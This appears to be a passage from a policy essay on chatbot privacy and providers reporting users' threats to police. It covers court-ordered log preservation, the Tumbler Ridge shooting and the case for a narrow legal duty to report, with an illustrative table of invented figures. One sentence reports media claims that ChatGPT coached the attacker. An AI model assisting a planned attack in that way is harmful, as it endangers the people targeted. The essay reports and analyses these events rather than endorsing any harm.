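The New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI affected far more people. The newspaper wanted evidence of how people used ChatGPT to obtain its articles, and argued that OpenAI was deleting some of it. In May 2025 the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, issued the preservation order mentioned earlier, which covered even chats that users had deleted. The obligation to keep new logs ended on 26 September. OpenAI normally removes deleted chats within 30 days, but by that date it could have been holding some that were more than five months old. The users weren't parties to the case and had done nothing to attract a court's attention.

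Wang later ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld that order in January 2026. Removing names only partly protects users, because someone who tells a chatbot their job, town and illness may still be recognisable.

A provider that promises to delete data after 30 days can therefore keep that promise only if no court orders otherwise. Storing data for less time would leave fewer past chats for a new order to cover, but a court could still order the provider to keep new ones.

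### Threats that providers reported

In September 2026 a 30-year-old woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, allegedly told Claude that she intended to "shoot up" the local sheriff's office. Early the next morning she allegedly mentioned a new gun and a "last chance". According to the arrest report, as described in Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026), Anthropic's software flagged the messages, reviewers read them and the company told the authorities. Deputies went to her home and detained her without incident. Anthropic has not publicly confirmed how it handled the case.

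According to *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026), the user faces a charge of making a written threat, a serious felony in Florida. The sheriff said she had described using AI like a "diary". That could matter legally, because the Florida offence covers threats sent in a way that lets another person view them. A paper diary in a drawer wouldn't normally qualify. If a court decides that a chatbot conversation does, it may be because the provider's staff can read it. In that case, monitoring would have helped make a private remark a crime, as well as revealing it to the police.

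Anthropic may still have been right to report her. She named a target, mentioned a gun and suggested urgency, which is about as clear as a written threat gets, and the reviewers couldn't have known whether she meant it.

The evidence of real danger is stronger in another Florida case. TechSpot reports that OpenAI contacted the FBI after a man repeatedly told ChatGPT how he planned to harm a former girlfriend. The FBI alerted the local police, who identified the woman and found that he had been sending her anonymous messages. They arrested him in May 2026, and in August he pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation. The police could check what he had told ChatGPT against his conduct outside it, which is usually impossible when a user has only typed threats to a chatbot.

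Two cases provide little evidence about how accurate providers' referrals are. OpenAI has not said how many it makes, and a referral that leads the police to a harmless person is unlikely to make the news.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before killing herself, according to the police. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI's misuse scans had picked up an account of hers about eight months earlier. The company banned the account in June 2025 for misuse "in furtherance of violent activities". Q107's *OpenAI's handling of Tumbler Ridge shooter info opens regulation questions* reports that OpenAI didn't tell the police because it did not consider the threat "imminent".

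*Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes, 2026) reports that OpenAI employees debated whether to go to the police, and that the company's leaders decided against it. OpenAI later cited the risk of "over-enforcement" and the distress that an unexpected police visit can cause a young person, according to The Tyee's *Tumbler Ridge Tragedy AI Regulation Failure* (2026).

After the ban, the attacker kept using ChatGPT through other accounts, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian public-interest law clinic. The ban also did not alert anyone who might have intervened. If someone may be planning violence, a ban alone could be worse than doing nothing, because it reveals that the company has noticed them and encourages them to hide.

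Nobody knows whether a report would have prevented the shooting. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, said it "looks like" OpenAI had the opportunity to prevent it. For a report to have done so, the police would have had to find grounds to act and then keep the attacker away from weapons for eight months. CIPPIC notes that the authorities are also investigating the mental health support she received and her access to weapons at home.

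Within weeks OpenAI said it had changed its policy and that, under the new one, it would have sent the messages to the police, according to the Centre for Media, Technology & Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages* (2026). After the event, it is easy to write a policy that would have caught a single known case. It would be more useful to know how many other people the new policy would have reported.

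Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's safety team and threatened to legislate if the company didn't quickly improve its protocols, according to Daily Sabah's *Canada warns OpenAI to boost safety or face gov't action*. In June the government introduced Bill C-34, which would require chatbot companies to act "responsibly". The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026) adds that the bill would set up crisis intervention protocols for cases involving self-harm, suicide or violence. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026).

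The pressure increased in September, when media reports suggested that ChatGPT had coached the attacker. Sharma asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney said that Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn. It wasn't clear whether he meant Bill C-34 or something new (The Canadian Press, *Parliament to address AI safety*, 2026).

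### Whether reporting should be compulsory

The main argument for a duty to report is that a private company shouldn't decide alone which threats the police hear about. Providers set their own thresholds, so the same message might lead to a police visit on one chatbot and no action on another. A company may also hesitate to report a user if the report would reveal that its product had helped them. Eby wants a consistent national threshold, according to CKOM, a Canadian radio station.

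The main argument against a broad duty to report is that it would overwhelm the police with reports about harmless people. Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, accepts that Canada could legislate but says that reporting every suspicion is "just not workable" (quoted in The Canadian Press, *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple*, 2026). People type violent things to chatbots because they are angry, joking, writing fiction or frightened by their own thoughts, and very few go on to attack anyone.

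Suppose a provider's reviewers read violent messages from 100,000 users a year, and ten of those users will later try to kill someone. The provider could report only imminent threats, or it could report every threat that seems serious. The table uses invented figures to show how the errors change between these two policies.

| | Imminent threats only | All serious threats |
|---|---|---|
| People reported | 500 | 20,000 |
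| Future attackers reported | 4 | 8 |
| Future attackers missed | 6 | 2 |
| Share of reports about people who would not have attacked | 99.2% | 99.96% |

The narrow rule misses 60 percent of the attackers, and the broad rule misses 20 percent. But the broad rule finds only four more attackers and produces 19,500 more reports, nearly 4,900 for each additional attacker. Almost every report is a false alarm under either rule, even though a person reads each message first, because reviewers can tell whether a threat sounds serious but not whether someone will carry it out.

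The broad rule could still be worthwhile, because a murder is so much worse than an unnecessary visit. If the police stopped two of the four extra attackers, and each would have killed three people, the rule would save six lives. At $1,000 of police time per report, it would cost $19.5 million, or $3.25 million per life saved. American regulators often value preventing a death at more than $10 million. On that basis, the rule would be worthwhile unless the average visit did more than about $2,000 worth of harm to the people involved.

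A quiet conversation with a trained officer might do much less harm than that, or even help, while armed police arriving at the home of a suicidal teenager could do far more harm. The calculation also leaves out people who stop confiding in a chatbot because they fear a visit, some of whom might have calmed down or found help by talking to it. The result also depends heavily on how often the police succeed. If they stopped only one in eight of the extra attackers, the benefit would be about $15 million, less than the cost of police time alone.

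A law's penalties for mistakes would matter as much as its wording. If a company faced a large fine for missing an attacker and no penalty for reporting a harmless user, it would report almost everybody. It would have some reason to do so even without a new law, because it could be sued. NetNewsLedger's *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?* (2026) mentions a California case in which OpenAI is accused of failing to alert the police about warning signs in a user's conversations. A company could also respond to a reporting duty by monitoring less, and in the US the Fourth Amendment would make it hard for lawmakers to fix that by requiring companies to search.

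The EU's Digital Services Act requires companies that host users' content to tell the authorities promptly if they become aware of information that makes them suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety. The Act also forbids governments from imposing a general obligation to monitor. Some chatbots may not count as hosting services, so the reporting duty may not cover all AI conversations.

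A narrow duty to report seems better than a broad one or none. It could apply when a trained reviewer has read the conversation in context and believes that the user really intends to kill or seriously injure someone. The threat wouldn't have to be imminent, since that condition kept the Tumbler Ridge account from being reported to the police. But the reviewer would need more than violent language, such as evidence of a particular target, access to a weapon or steps already taken. The first report could go to a specialist unit that includes mental health workers, which would decide whether anyone needed to visit. A company that made a reasonable decision and recorded its reasons shouldn't face a penalty if the decision turned out to be wrong.

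Such a duty would probably miss more attackers than the broad rule and produce more false alarms than the imminent-only rule. Providers don't publish the figures needed to estimate either difference. A law could require each provider to disclose how many users it reports and how many it considers reporting but doesn't. The police could record how many reports involved a real danger and how many involved someone who was only writing a story.
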